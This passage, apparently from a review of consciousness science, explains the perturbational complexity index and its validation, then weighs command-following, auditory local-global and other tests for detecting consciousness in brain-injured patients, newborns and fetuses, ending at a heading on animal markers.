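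In *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013) reasoned that each experience differs from a vast number of others the person could have had, and that each comes as a whole. A conscious brain therefore needs areas that do different things (differentiation) and that also influence one another (integration). Earlier measures captured only one of the two. The bispectral index, which summarises the frequency content of the EEG, varies widely between people and between anaesthetics. Measures of synchrony between areas capture integration but not differentiation, and synchrony can rise under propofol, a common anaesthetic, and during seizures.

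### From a pulse to a number

Researchers use transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the scalp delivers about 200 brief pulses to one spot on the cortex. Sixty EEG electrodes record the response, and averaging over the pulses removes most of the activity that the pulses did not cause. The researchers then use a model of the head to estimate the current at each point in the cortex from the voltages at the scalp. A statistical test sets a threshold for each point, and the researchers write 1 for each moment the current there exceeds it and 0 otherwise. This produces a table with a row for each point and a column for each moment in the first 300 milliseconds after the pulse.

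A compression algorithm then counts how many different patterns it needs to describe the table. This count, the Lempel-Ziv complexity, is *c* in the formula of Casali and colleagues:

PCI = *c* × log₂*L* ÷ (*L* × *H*)

*H* = −*p* log₂*p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Here *L* is the number of entries in the table and *p* is the share of them that are ones.

To count the pieces in a string of digits, the algorithm reads from left to right and ends a piece as soon as it can no longer copy the current stretch from earlier in the string.

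| | String | Pieces | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive | 0101010101010101 | 0 / 1 / 01010101010101 | 3 |
| Varied | 0001101001110101 | 0 / 001 / 10 / 100 / 111 / 0101 | 6 |

After the first two digits of the repetitive string, the single instruction "keep copying the digit two places back" produces the rest. New stretches keep appearing in the varied string. Both strings contain eight ones, so the difference comes entirely from the order of the digits.

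The normalised scores for the 16-digit strings, 0.75 and 1.5, don't mean much because the strings are too short. Longer strings give more meaningful scores. An alternating string of 1,024 digits still divides into only three pieces and scores 3 × 10 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.03, while a random string of that length divides into more than a hundred and scores around 1.

The term *H* corrects for the number of ones. A table that is nearly all zeros is easy to describe whatever its pattern, and *H*, which is 1 when half the entries are ones, shrinks towards 0 as ones become rare. Dividing by *H* keeps a response from scoring low just because it is small. A purely local response scores low because its ones sit together in a few rows for a short time, forming a block that a few patterns can describe. A uniform wave fills much of the table with ones, but it also scores low because the rows are nearly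 identical. The score is high only if many areas respond and switch on and off at different times.

Casali and colleagues found both kinds of low score in one volunteer. While the volunteer was awake, a pulse of 90 volts per metre set off a varied chain of activity, and the PCI was 0.51. The same pulse in non-REM sleep, the mostly dreamless kind that dominates the early night, produced a brief local response and a PCI of 0.21. A pulse of 160 volts per metre in the same stage of sleep activated much of the cortex for a few hundred milliseconds, but the PCI was only 0.23.

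Random noise is also hard to compress, so it could raise the score. According to *Segregated brain state during hypnosis*, which used the technique, a score of 1 would indicate a completely segregated or random system, and normal wakefulness falls between 0 and 1. Noise and muscle twitches have little effect on the score because the table keeps only activity that reliably follows the pulse, a filter that passive recordings lack.

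### Setting the scale

Casali and colleagues calculated PCI for 32 healthy people and 20 patients with severe brain injuries. Some patients had unresponsive wakefulness syndrome (formerly called the vegetative state), in which they opened their eyes but showed only reflexes. Others were minimally conscious, with slight but definite signs of awareness such as following an object with their eyes. Two had locked-in syndrome, so they were aware but could communicate only through eye movements.

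| Condition | People | Range of PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Healthy, light propofol sedation | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Healthy, non-REM sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Healthy, midazolam | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Healthy, propofol anaesthesia | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
| Healthy, xenon | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |
| Recovered from the minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
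| Minimally conscious | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Unresponsive wakefulness | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |

*Ranges from Casali and colleagues.*

Every healthy waking score was higher than every score from sleep or anaesthesia. The waking scores hardly depended on where the coil was, how strong the pulse was or whether the person's eyes were open. Sleep and three drugs with different mechanisms lowered the index to about the same level, so the index is unlikely to reflect a side effect of one drug. But the groups were small, and Casali and colleagues called for a larger, independent sample of patients.

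*Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues, 2016) first validated the perturbational complexity index on 150 people who could report whether they had been conscious. They were healthy volunteers and brain-injured patients able to communicate. The recordings covered wakefulness, unconsciousness and disconnected consciousness, in which a person has experiences, such as dreams, while cut off from their surroundings.

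The researchers set the cut-off with a receiver operating characteristic analysis, which compares sensitivity and specificity at different thresholds to find the best one. A cut-off of about 0.31 classified the whole benchmark group correctly, with 100 per cent sensitivity and specificity.

That figure probably overstates the test's accuracy, because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same people they then scored with it. Even with a cut-off fixed in advance, finding no errors in a hundred cases would be compatible with a true error rate of about 3 per cent. The figure also depends on the accuracy of the reports used to sort people into conscious and unconscious.

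### Dreaming and ketamine

Most awake people respond and most anaesthetised people do not, so an index of responsiveness would give much the same results as PCI in these two groups. Dreaming and ketamine help distinguish responsiveness from consciousness, because in both a person is unresponsive but may be having vivid experiences.

Casali and colleagues recorded one volunteer through all the stages of sleep. The volunteer's PCI was 0.39 while falling asleep, low in non-REM sleep, and 0.46 in REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams. On waking from REM sleep, the volunteer described a dream.

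The anaesthetic experiment is better evidence. In *Consciousness and complexity during unresponsiveness induced by propofol, xenon, and ketamine* (2015), Sarasso, Boly and colleagues made volunteers unresponsive with one of the three drugs. PCI was low under propofol and xenon, and volunteers given either drug later reported no experience. PCI was high under ketamine, and volunteers later reported long, vivid dreams unrelated to their surroundings. Behaviour was the same in all three groups, so it cannot explain why the scores and the reports varied together.

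All of these reports came after the event, and a report of a dream is better evidence of experience than a report of nothing is of its absence. Someone who describes a long dream on waking very probably had one. Someone who remembers nothing may have had no experience or may have forgotten it, and propofol impairs memory. The benchmark's conscious cases are therefore fairly secure, but its unconscious cases depend on the assumption that people who reported no experience had not forgotten one.

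Bajwa, Nilsen and colleagues (2025), in *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures*, tried to get around the forgetting. They sedated 20 volunteers with propofol until only shouting their name and squeezing the shoulder muscle would rouse them. They woke each volunteer up to three times while the drug was still flowing and immediately asked what they had experienced. Of 52 awakenings, 23 produced no usable answer. In 24 of the other 29, people reported an experience, in several cases a scene or a story, and one volunteer described being part of a wolf pack.

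The volunteers' average PCI score had nevertheless fallen from about 54 awake to 22 under sedation. Bajwa and colleagues used a variant of the index that has a different scale. Scores under sedation were slightly higher for the few awakenings without dreams than for those with dreams, but the difference was not significant.

This is the most serious known mismatch between the score and a person's state. It also casts doubt on the earlier calibration, because Casali and colleagues counted volunteers as unconscious once they stopped responding to mild shaking, even if pain could still rouse them. Bajwa and colleagues sedated their volunteers to a similar depth. If most of them were dreaming, some of the people counted as unconscious in 2013 may have been dreaming too.

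The index can be defended in several ways. The comparison within sedation included only five awakenings without experience, so it had little statistical power. The recording also lasted about ten minutes and ended a minute before the awakening, whereas a dream report may concern only the last few moments. Jaakko Nieminen and colleagues had earlier studied the brain's responses to pulses delivered just before people woke from sleep. When people reported no experience, the response had a larger negative wave and stayed in step with the pulse for a shorter time. Responses to pulses further from the awakening showed no such difference. The response to a pulse may therefore carry information about dreaming that is lost when the index averages over minutes.

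The dream reports may also have been false. Propofol makes people talkative, and being woken roughly could itself cause an experience. To check whether volunteers were making things up, Bajwa and colleagues asked them to repeat a list of words and to name the countries of real and invented cities. The volunteers could repeat the words and rarely made up answers.

Low scores might also reflect experience that is faint or fragmentary rather than absent, but the evidence for this is poor. Aamodt, Nilsen and colleagues (2023), in *EEG Lempel-Ziv complexity varies with sleep stage*, woke sleepers repeatedly and found that the complexity of their ongoing EEG varied with sleep stage but not with whether they had been dreaming. According to a 2026 review, *Cognitive Processing and EEG Complexity*, the group had once found more complexity at the back of the cortex when dreams were more perceptual,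 but did not replicate the finding when they repeated the study. Several researchers worked on both the sleep and the propofol studies, so another laboratory should repeat the work.

These results suggest that a person can have experiences while scoring as low as someone in dreamless sleep, but they don't suggest that unconscious people score high. They therefore weaken low scores as evidence of unconsciousness much more than high scores as evidence of consciousness. Bajwa and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop calling states of low complexity unconscious.

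### Unresponsive patients

The index matters most for patients who cannot say whether they are conscious. Casarotto and colleagues found scores above their cut-off in 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients (94.7 per cent) and 9 of 43 unresponsive patients. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* reports a replication with the same cut-off in a separately collected sample, where 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and 4 of 11 unresponsive patients had high scores. Most of the other unresponsive patients had the slow, stereotyped response typical of deep sleep.

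Together, the two studies found high scores in 47 of 50 minimally conscious patients, an impressive sensitivity given that these patients show only fleeting behavioural signs of consciousness. In the replication, PCI also did better than an expert reading of the resting EEG. *Dissociations between spontaneous EEG features and the Perturbational Complexity Index*, by Casarotto, Hassan and colleagues, reports high scores in all its minimally conscious patients, including some whose resting EEG was dominated by the slow delta waves that doctors associate with unconsciousness.

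The high scores of 13 of the 54 unresponsive patients are harder to interpret. These patients may be conscious but unable to show it, because the injury has damaged the pathways for movement, hearing or language. Or their cortex may be able to support consciousness even though they were not conscious during the test. Casarotto and colleagues are right to say only that such patients "may retain a capacity for consciousness", because a pulse tests how the cortex can respond, not what, if anything, the person is experiencing. The cut-off may also misclassify some damaged brains, since the brain-injured people in the benchmark group were all well enough to communicate.

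Likelihood ratios show how far a score should change a doctor's opinion. Suppose a doctor starts with a 15 per cent probability that an unresponsive patient is conscious, and the index has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.97. The specificity is an assumption, used because 100 per cent is implausible. A high score raises the probability to about 85 per cent, and a low score reduces it to about 1 per cent. Now suppose the index misses half of all conscious patients, because many have dreamlike experiences of the kind that Bajwa and colleagues' volunteers described. A high score then raises the probability to about 75 per cent, but a low score reduces it only to about 8 per cent.

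Independent evidence could narrow down what a high score means. Casali and colleagues proposed testing the index on unresponsive patients whose brain activity shows that they are following spoken instructions. Patients who recover are another source of evidence. In 2012 Mario Rosanova and colleagues, whose recordings were used for some of the patients in the 2013 study, repeatedly tested vegetative patients with magnetic pulses. In those who recovered consciousness, widespread and varied responses returned before they could communicate reliably.

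An index that rises before behaviour improves would be valuable for prognosis, but recovery is an imperfect check on whether a patient was conscious when tested. A patient with a healthy cortex may be unconscious on the day of the test and wake up months later, while another may be conscious throughout and never regain any movement. If high-scoring patients recover more often, the index may be measuring only the condition of the cortex.

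Some low scores have a technical cause. A pulse aimed at damaged tissue may produce no EEG response, so the index cannot be calculated reliably. Casali and colleagues therefore avoided visible lesions and tried up to four sites per patient, though skull damage and drains sometimes made a site inaccessible. Later studies usually keep the highest score from any site. In *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, a review by an international expert group, Ziemann, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe navigation with brain images as essential for patients with lesions. They also warn that the pulse can overload the EEG amplifiers and make muscles of the scalp, face and neck twitch, and that muscle signals are particularly hard to remove. Three of Bajwa and colleagues' 20 healthy volunteers could not complete the part of the study that used pulses.

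### Faster versions and measures without a pulse

The original index needs a dense array of electrodes and an estimate of where in the cortex the signals arose. A later version, PCI-ST (for "state transitions"), skips the estimate. It reduces the averaged response to a few components and counts how often each one changes state after the pulse, compared with before it. EBRAINS, a European platform for brain research, describes tests on 108 healthy people and 108 brain-injured patients in which PCI-ST was as accurate as the original. Researchers also tried it on nine people with electrodes inside the brain, using small electrical pulses. Bajwa and colleagues used PCI-ST, so their results apply directly to the original index only if the two versions are interchangeable.

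Other researchers have measured the complexity of brain responses without a magnetic coil. *Assessing the state of consciousness for individual patients using complex, statistical stimuli* describes playing complex sounds and measuring the complexity of the brain's response when the sounds' statistical properties changed. Combined with an ordinary brain wave evoked by sound, the measure separated minimally conscious from unresponsive patients. The method is cheaper and easier than a magnetic pulse, but it lacks one of PCI's main advantages, independence from the senses, so a conscious patient with damaged hearing could fail it.

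The simplest approach is to apply Lempel-Ziv compression to the ongoing EEG. Bajwa and colleagues marked each moment as 1 or 0 according to whether the signal's amplitude was above its median, then divided the resulting complexity by that of the same digits in random order. *Complexity of Multi-Dimensional Spontaneous EEG Decreases during Propofol Induced General Anaesthesia* (2015) showed that this kind of complexity falls as propofol takes effect. But it also falls for other reasons. In Bajwa and colleagues' volunteers, it was 0.325 with eyes open, 0.309 with eyes closed and 0.274 under sedation. Closing the eyes, which does not make a person unconscious, accounted for about a third of the total drop.

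Colombo, Napolitani and colleagues (2019), in *The spectral exponent of the resting EEG indexes the presence of consciousness*, studied how steeply EEG power falls as frequency rises under the same three anaesthetics that Sarasso and colleagues used. Van Maldegem, Vohryzek and colleagues, in *Connectome harmonic decomposition tracks the presence of disconnected consciousness during ketamine-induced unresponsiveness*, applied another measure based on the brain's wiring to the ketamine state.

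Researchers have recently also studied what produces the complexity. *Thermodynamics of consciousness* (2026) compares existing PCI scores with measures of how far brain activity is from equilibrium, a condition in which a recording would look statistically the same played forwards or backwards. *Nonequilibrium brain dynamics elicited as the origin of perturbative complexity* (2025) perturbs computer models of individual brains one region at a time. The simulated PCI-ST averaged 130 for healthy people, 122 for minimally conscious patients and 116 for unresponsive ones. The standard deviations were 22 to 28, so the groups overlap heavily. The models therefore reproduce the order of the groups but not the near-perfect separation of individual people.

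Agreement with PCI provides only limited support for any of these measures. If researchers validate a new measure against PCI, or against the same contrast between wakefulness and anaesthesia, they rely on the same uncertain classification of some conditions as unconscious.

### The link to integrated information theory

Integrated information theory directly inspired PCI. Giulio Tononi, who proposed the theory, helped develop the index and took part in the 2015 and 2016 studies. The developers meant PCI as a rough, practical stand-in for Φ, the theory's measure of integrated information. A critic of the theory might therefore suspect that PCI is built on the assumptions it should be used to test.

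For awake, sleeping and anaesthetised adults, the index mostly does not depend on the theory that suggested it. The researchers based the cut-off on what people reported, so the index can separate dreamers from dreamless sleepers even if the theory is wrong. Bajwa and colleagues note that another theory, the global neuronal workspace theory, also links consciousness to complex brain activity.

PCI's success is only modest evidence for integrated information theory. The index measures how compressible a short response recorded at the scalp is, whereas the theory's Φ depends on a system's whole causal structure. Scientific American's *A New Method to Measure Consciousness Discovered* puts the number of EEG channels at about a billionth of the number of neurons. That may be enough for a yes-or-no question, as the article points out, but it is far too few to work out how the neurons affect one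 another.

Integrated information theory matters more when patients cannot report their experience. If an unresponsive patient scores 0.40 and never recovers, nothing the patient does will confirm or refute the score. The only reason to trust it is then that the patient's brain resembles those of people who could report, unless one also accepts the theory.

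## Tests for patients and infants who cannot report

Unlike the perturbational complexity index, some tests look for signs that a patient is conscious of something in particular, such as an instruction, a pattern of tones or a story. Researchers designed most of these tests for adults with severe brain injuries and have since tried one on newborns and fetuses.

### Disorders of consciousness

A severe brain injury can leave a person in a coma, with closed eyes and no sign of waking even in response to pain. Some patients later progress to unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, in which their eyes open but they show only reflexes, or to a minimally conscious state. Doctors call this state "plus" if the patient obeys commands or speaks intelligibly, and "minus" if the patient shows only other signs of awareness, such as following a moving object with the eyes. Patients have emerged from the minimally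 conscious state once they can use everyday objects properly or answer simple yes-or-no questions correctly.

The standard bedside examination is the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, which covers hearing, vision, movement, speech, communication and arousal. *Auditory Event-Related "Global Effect" Predicts Recovery of Overt Consciousness* (Perez, Valente and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 40 per cent of initial diagnoses prove wrong when experts examine the patient. Among patients whom experts consider unresponsive, around 15 per cent still show brain activity that suggests more awareness than their behaviour does.

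Even a correct diagnosis only describes behaviour. Startling at a noise uses the brainstem, while following an object with the eyes takes a network of cortical areas. But the cortex also does a great deal unconsciously, so Perez and colleagues argue that a diagnosis of minimal consciousness is better evidence of a working cortex than of a conscious patient. If they are right, researchers cannot assume that the line between unresponsive and minimally conscious patients separates unconscious patients from conscious ones, although they often judge new tests by how well the tests reproduce that line.

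### Imagining tennis

In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues used fMRI to scan a 23-year-old woman who had suffered a severe head injury five months earlier and was diagnosed as being in a vegetative state, now called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. They asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. Her brain activity in each task was similar to that of healthy volunteers, according to *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, a 2024 review. The two tasks suit this test because they engage different brain areas. As examples, Negro and Mudrik give the supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movements, for tennis and the hippocampus, which is important for memory and finding one's way, for the walk.

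The tests look for brain activity that the patient sustains for minutes, which takes memory, attention and persistence as well as an understanding of the instruction. This counts against the suspicion that the word "tennis" alone could set off the activity in a brain that understands nothing. Bayne and colleagues consider a different worry, that people sometimes obey commands during absence seizures, brief epileptic episodes in which they seem to lose awareness. But it is unclear whether these people are fully unconscious, and they carry out only well-practised actions such as walking or clenching a fist, which are very different from imagining a tennis match on request.

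Doctors now use the term cognitive motor dissociation when a patient's brain activity shows that they are following commands but their behaviour does not. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of the condition, with data on 353 adults from six centres in several countries. Half had traumatic injuries, and the median time since injury was about eight months. Each patient had a bedside examination and, within a week of it, a command-following test with fMRI, EEG or both. The commands included imagining playing tennis, opening and closing a hand, and imagining opening and closing a hand.

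| Response to commands at the bedside | Patients | Passed on fMRI or EEG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 241 | 60 (25%) |
| – in coma or unresponsive | about 140 | about 28 (20%) |
| – minimally conscious "minus" | about 101 | about 32 (32%) |
| Present | 112 | 43 (38%) |

*Figures from Bodien and colleagues. The two approximate rows follow from the percentages they give.*

One in four unresponsive patients covertly follows commands, according to a widely quoted result. As the table shows, "unresponsive" here means unresponsive to commands, and the group includes many patients whom doctors already considered minimally conscious. Among those diagnosed with coma or unresponsive wakefulness, whom doctors had classed as unconscious, the share was closer to one in five, which is still large.

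The last row matters most for interpreting a failure. All 112 of these patients had obeyed commands, spoken intelligibly or recovered further, yet 69 (62 per cent) failed the brain test. Some healthy people fail too. When the centres tested their methods on groups of 5 to 16 volunteers, 70 to 100 per cent of each group passed. Bodien and colleagues point out that imagining an action for minutes is harder than squeezing a hand once, that patients' alertness fluctuates, and that the centres chose strict statistical criteria to avoid false positives.

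Treating the 112 patients as known conscious cases gives a sensitivity of 0.38. The specificity is unknown. If it is 0.99 and a doctor starts with a 15 per cent probability that a patient is conscious, a pass raises that probability to about 87 per cent, while a failure lowers it only to about 10 per cent. If the specificity is 0.95, a pass raises the probability to about 57 per cent, and a failure still lowers it to about 10 per cent. A failure probably lowers it even less than this, because conscious patients who have lost the ability to understand speech are bound to fail. Columbia University Irving Medical Center, one of the institutions involved, reports that its researchers are developing tests that do not depend on language.

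Some of the positive results may be false alarms. Agreement between fMRI and EEG was little better than chance, with a score of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Bodien and colleagues suggest that awareness may have fluctuated between sessions or that the two methods measure different things. But two tests of the same ability would normally agree more than this, even if both missed many patients, as long as neither gave false alarms. The share of covert responders also ranged from 2 per cent at one centre to 45 per cent at another, probably because the centres recruited different patients and used different methods, so one in four is a poor guide to how many patients in an ordinary hospital would pass.

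### The global effect

In 2009 Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues published the local–global paradigm, a test built on the idea that a patient who cannot follow an instruction might still notice a pattern. The patient hears groups of five tones. The first four are identical, and the fifth either matches them or differs. Within a block of trials, one kind of group is common and the other is rare, making up about a fifth of the total.

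| Block | Common group | Rare group | What the rare group violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AAAAA | AAAAB | The local and the global pattern |
| 2 | AAAAB | AAAAA | The global pattern only |

A local oddball is a tone that differs from those just before it, like the B in AAAAB. A global oddball is a group of tones that differs from the groups the listener has come to expect. In the second block, where most groups end with a different tone, five identical tones are a global oddball but contain no local one, so they surprise only a listener who has registered the usual pattern. The brain has to remember one sound for a fraction of a second to detect a local oddball, but it has to track a pattern over many seconds to detect a global one.

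Local and global oddballs produce different brain responses. *Neural detection of complex sound sequences or of statistical regularities* (Naccache, King and colleagues, 2015) places the response to local oddballs at 120 to 250 milliseconds after the last tone. This response includes the mismatch negativity, which persists in sleep. The response to global oddballs, called the global effect, lasts from about 250 to 700 milliseconds and is a form of the P3b.

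The 2009 study and its successors found that all healthy volunteers who counted the rare groups showed the global effect. When volunteers did a visual task instead, the effect disappeared, but the early response to local oddballs remained. When volunteers listened without instructions, only those who noticed the rule showed the effect. *Pupil dilation response elicited by violations of auditory regularities* (2023) describes the same result for pupil dilation. In the first eight patients tested, only the conscious ones showed the global effect.

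The P3b's weakness as a neural correlate of consciousness matters little for this test, which requires only that the wave not occur in unconscious people. Perez and colleagues say its absence in unconscious people is the one point both sides of the P3b dispute agree on, but that overstates the agreement.

Because the effect is absent in distracted people, the test will miss many conscious patients. Perez and colleagues explain that a patient has to hear the tones, attend to them, grasp how the groups are built, hold this in memory and recognise the exceptions, and that each step adds a chance of failing. A conscious patient with an 85 per cent chance of managing each of four such steps would pass only about half the time.

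Perez and colleagues looked for the global effect in 309 patients at a Paris hospital. It appeared in 52 per cent of patients who had emerged from the minimally conscious state, 23 per cent of minimally conscious patients and 23 per cent of unresponsive patients. At face value, the effect is only about twice as common in patients known to be conscious as in patients thought to be unconscious. Used as a likelihood ratio, this would raise the probability that a patient is conscious from a prior of 15 per cent to only about 28 per cent.

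Supporters of the test reply that the unresponsive patients who show the effect are conscious and have been misdiagnosed. In an earlier study, only two of 20 unresponsive patients showed it, and both had improved to a minimally conscious state within four days. But if every positive result in an unresponsive patient counts as hidden consciousness, no result could count as a false alarm. The defence therefore needs independent support, which the patients' later outcomes might provide.

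Perez and colleagues telephoned relatives six months later. Of the 40 surviving patients who had shown the effect, 32 had clearly recovered consciousness, compared with 60 of the 103 who had not shown it. The difference was not statistically significant when the researchers excluded patients who had already emerged from the minimally conscious state when tested. They suspect that the remaining group was too small, which is possible, but the patients who most need the test are those who had not yet emerged, and the follow-up supports it least for them. The procedure may also have inflated the number of positives, because a patient with several recordings counted as positive if any of them showed the effect. The researchers discarded a third of all recordings for poor quality.

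### Can an unconscious brain detect the pattern?

Tzovara, Simonin and colleagues in Lausanne posed a more direct challenge in *Neural detection of complex sound sequences in the absence of consciousness* (2015). They tested 24 people in a coma after cardiac arrest, recording each patient's brain responses on the first day, while the patient was sedated and cooled to 33 °C, and again on the second day, after rewarming. The tones differed in length instead of pitch. For each recording, they trained an algorithm on some of the trials to distinguish the responses to common and rare groups of tones, then tested it on the others. The algorithm succeeded in 10 of the 24 patients. Five of those 10 were cooled and sedated at the time, and all five had the lowest possible score on a scale of arousal.

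Naccache and colleagues, who included Bekinschtein and Dehaene, objected that the patients might not have been unconscious. Patients undergoing cooling often receive a paralysing drug, which makes it hard to judge their state from behaviour. The group's main objection was that an algorithm can detect a difference between common and rare groups in two periods, and only the later difference reflects the global effect. Before about 250 milliseconds, the algorithm can pick up changes in the mismatch negativity, which depends on how often a change of tone occurs. That response requires no grasp of the pattern and no consciousness. In the Naccache group's own data, an algorithm trained on groups ending in one way could still recognise rare groups ending in the other way, but only if it used the late period. They believed that Tzovara's group had mostly found early differences, and complained that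 it had declined to share its data.

In their *Reply*, Tzovara, Simonin and colleagues said that doctors gave the paralysing drug only intermittently, to stop marked shivering, and never after rewarming. The patients had not responded to strong pain. The result also held in blocks where the rare group contained no local oddball, so the researchers did not think the mismatch negativity could explain it. They denied having found only early differences, and showed that the awake volunteers in whom the algorithm worked had differences after 300 milliseconds.

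Tzovara and colleagues have the stronger case about the patients' state, since sedated patients who cannot be woken by pain on the first day after a cardiac arrest are about as likely to be unconscious as any living patient. The dispute about timing remains open because the letter presents late differences in four awake volunteers but not in the patients.

The algorithm succeeded in only 6 of 21 awake, healthy volunteers (29 per cent) and in 12 of 48 recordings from comatose patients (25 per cent). Tzovara and colleagues attribute the low rate among volunteers to their older age, the harder discrimination between tone lengths and a strict statistical criterion. A result almost equally common in both groups has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so this version of the test would be useless as a marker whichever side is right about the mechanism.

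Sedation and sleep offer another way to look for the effect in unconscious people. In *Modulation of Auditory Novelty Processing by Dexmedetomidine and Natural Sleep* (2025), Nourski, Steinschneider and colleagues played groups of five vowels to 11 people who had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their epilepsy. Seven received dexmedetomidine, a sedative that produces a sleep-like state, and five were studied during daytime sleep; one person did both. Brain responses to global oddballs fell steeply at light doses, when people could still respond to the researchers, and stopped in sleep. Brain responses to local oddballs weakened more gradually. Once people no longer responded to the researchers, these brain responses were lost outside the auditory cortex but continued inside it.

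The same group had earlier found this pattern with propofol, which acts on the brain differently, so the pattern is probably not specific to one drug. It supports the claim that unconscious people do not show the global effect, but it also shows that conscious people lose the effect easily. The spread of the local response beyond the auditory cortex followed the loss of responsiveness more closely than the loss of the global effect did. Nourski and colleagues caution that some of their unresponsive volunteers may have been dreaming.

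Pelentritou, Cataldi and colleagues (2024), researchers in Lausanne and Bern, published the hypotheses and methods for a new coma study in advance, in *Complex auditory regularity processing across levels of consciousness in coma*, so that they cannot adjust them to fit the data. They plan to record 30 patients on the first day after cardiac arrest, using 63 electrodes instead of the 19 in the 2015 study, and they expect to find the global effect whether or not the patient recovers. They also note reports of a P3b in sleep and in response to sounds that people did not consciously perceive, so Perez and colleagues' claim of a consensus goes too far.

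In a related 2025 experiment, Pelentritou and others played sounds to 48 comatose patients, in one condition timing each sound to the heartbeat. When one of these timed sounds was omitted, the brains of patients who survived responded differently than in the control conditions, and their hearts slowed. The researchers conclude that an unconscious brain can learn how sounds relate to the heartbeat. The finding weakens the general argument that tracking a pattern over several seconds requires consciousness. It does not refute the global effect as a marker, because detecting a missing sound is simpler than detecting an unusual group of sounds.

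A September 2026 review, *Auditory Evoked Potentials Across Cognitive States*, describes the late global effect as fairly specific to consciousness but too insensitive for its absence to rule consciousness out. It also cites a 2026 systematic review of 24 studies with 1,562 adults, which found that the P300, the family of waves that includes the P3b, predicted patients' outcomes inconsistently. A late global effect is probably good evidence that an unresponsive adult is conscious, but it is weaker evidence than a sustained response to a command.

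### Smells, stories and syllables

The sniff test, which Anat Arzi and colleagues published in 2020, requires no hearing, no understanding of language and no control of the limbs. Researchers present pleasant and unpleasant odours and record how the patient sniffs. The patient passes if the sniffing changes in the way it does in conscious people. Passing shows less than following a command does, because people may change their breathing in response to a bad smell without deciding to.

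In the narrative comprehension test, which Lorina Naci and colleagues introduced in 2014, the patient watches part of a film or listens to its soundtrack while researchers record brain activity. They compare the recording with those of healthy people, looking especially for the executive processing (planning, attention and keeping track of information) needed to follow a plot. The patient does not have to obey any instructions. But someone who drifts off or can't follow the soundtrack may fail, and failing the test doesn't rule out that the patient was enjoying the music, for instance.

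Two studies from 2026 use rhythm to test how patients process speech. In *The diagnostic and prognostic value of auditory statistical learning ability*, patients heard a continuous stream of three-syllable nonsense words. The only clue to where each word began and ended was which syllables tended to follow one another. A brain that has learned the words should respond at the rhythm of the words as well as that of the syllables. The response was statistically significant in the healthy and minimally conscious groups but not in the unresponsive group. The researchers infer that this learning "may require only a minimal level of conscious involvement". Even this cautious reading may be too strong, since a non-significant result in the unresponsive group does not show that those patients lack the ability.

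*Residual Language Abilities Correlate With Diagnosis and Prognosis*, the other 2026 study, played patients a syllable every 300 milliseconds, in four-syllable phrases. A brain that groups the syllables into phrases should show an additional rhythm of one cycle every 1.2 seconds. How well patients processed this structure was related to their diagnosis and to their condition a year later. This is ambiguous evidence for a marker of consciousness, because a cortex healthy enough to group syllables may also be healthy enough to recover, whether or not the patient was conscious during the recording.

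One session is not enough, whichever test researchers use. In *Decoding Analyses Show Dynamic Waxing and Waning of Event-Related Potentials* (2025), an algorithm tried to distinguish the brain's responses to different sounds in three comatose patients. It failed for all three in the first part of the first day, succeeded for two later that day, and succeeded for all three by the third day. These were early responses that also occur without consciousness, so the study provides little evidence about whether the patients were conscious. But if even automatic responses come and go within hours, a single missing response to a harder test is very weak evidence that a patient is unconscious.

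### Newborns and fetuses

Infants cannot follow instructions, such as a request to imagine a tennis match, but they can listen to tones. Researchers have found the global effect in three-month-olds and newborns, and in 2021 Moser and colleagues reported possible evidence of it in fetuses after 35 weeks of gestation. Healthy adults who listen without instructions show the effect only if they have noticed the rule. If the same holds for infants, a newborn who shows the effect has consciously noticed a pattern in the sounds.

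Tim Bayne says in The Transmitter that he has used the global effect to support claims about when consciousness emerges in human development. Many researchers see the results as some evidence that young infants are conscious and, more tentatively, that late fetuses are.

Bayne also doubts the argument, because a brain response that marks consciousness in adults may not mark it in infants. Researchers trust the global effect in adults because it goes with what adults report, but infants cannot report anything. The dispute over coma gives this worry some support, since a newborn's brain might also detect the pattern without consciousness. Researchers also can't simply apply the adult test for excluding automatic responses to infants. Naccache and colleagues used adult recordings to set the boundary between these responses and the global effect at about 250 milliseconds. Infant brains respond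 more slowly, so an automatic response could come late enough to be mistaken for the global effect.

Fetuses spend most of their time in sleep-like states, and in adults the effect disappears during sleep. If a fetus shows the effect, either it was awake for part of the recording, or its response differs from the adult one in a way that makes the comparison doubtful. Researchers could investigate this by recording the fetus's state along with its responses to the tones.

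A missing effect is even less informative in fetuses than in patients. Researchers have not clearly found the effect before 35 weeks, but this does not suggest that consciousness begins then, because even alert adults stop showing it when they attend to something else. A younger fetus could feel pain or pressure without being able to remember a pattern of tones.

Conclusions about infants are also harder to check later than conclusions about patients. For patients, Bayne and colleagues consider recovery of full consciousness a reasonable outcome for judging a test, and some patients who recover can describe what they remember. For infants, the right outcome is much less clear, because nearly all of them grow into children who can report their experiences, whether or not they showed the global effect at birth, and none of them can say what it was like to hear the tones.

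## Functional markers in animals

Researchers can't ask a bee what it saw. Its brain has no cortex and only about a million neurons, compared with nearly a hundred billion in a human brain, so looking for a P3b or a high complexity score would make little sense. Functional markers avoid these problems because they concern what an animal can do with information, such as learn that a sound predicts food. The difficulty is choosing abilities that are related to consciousness.

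### The facilitation hypothesis

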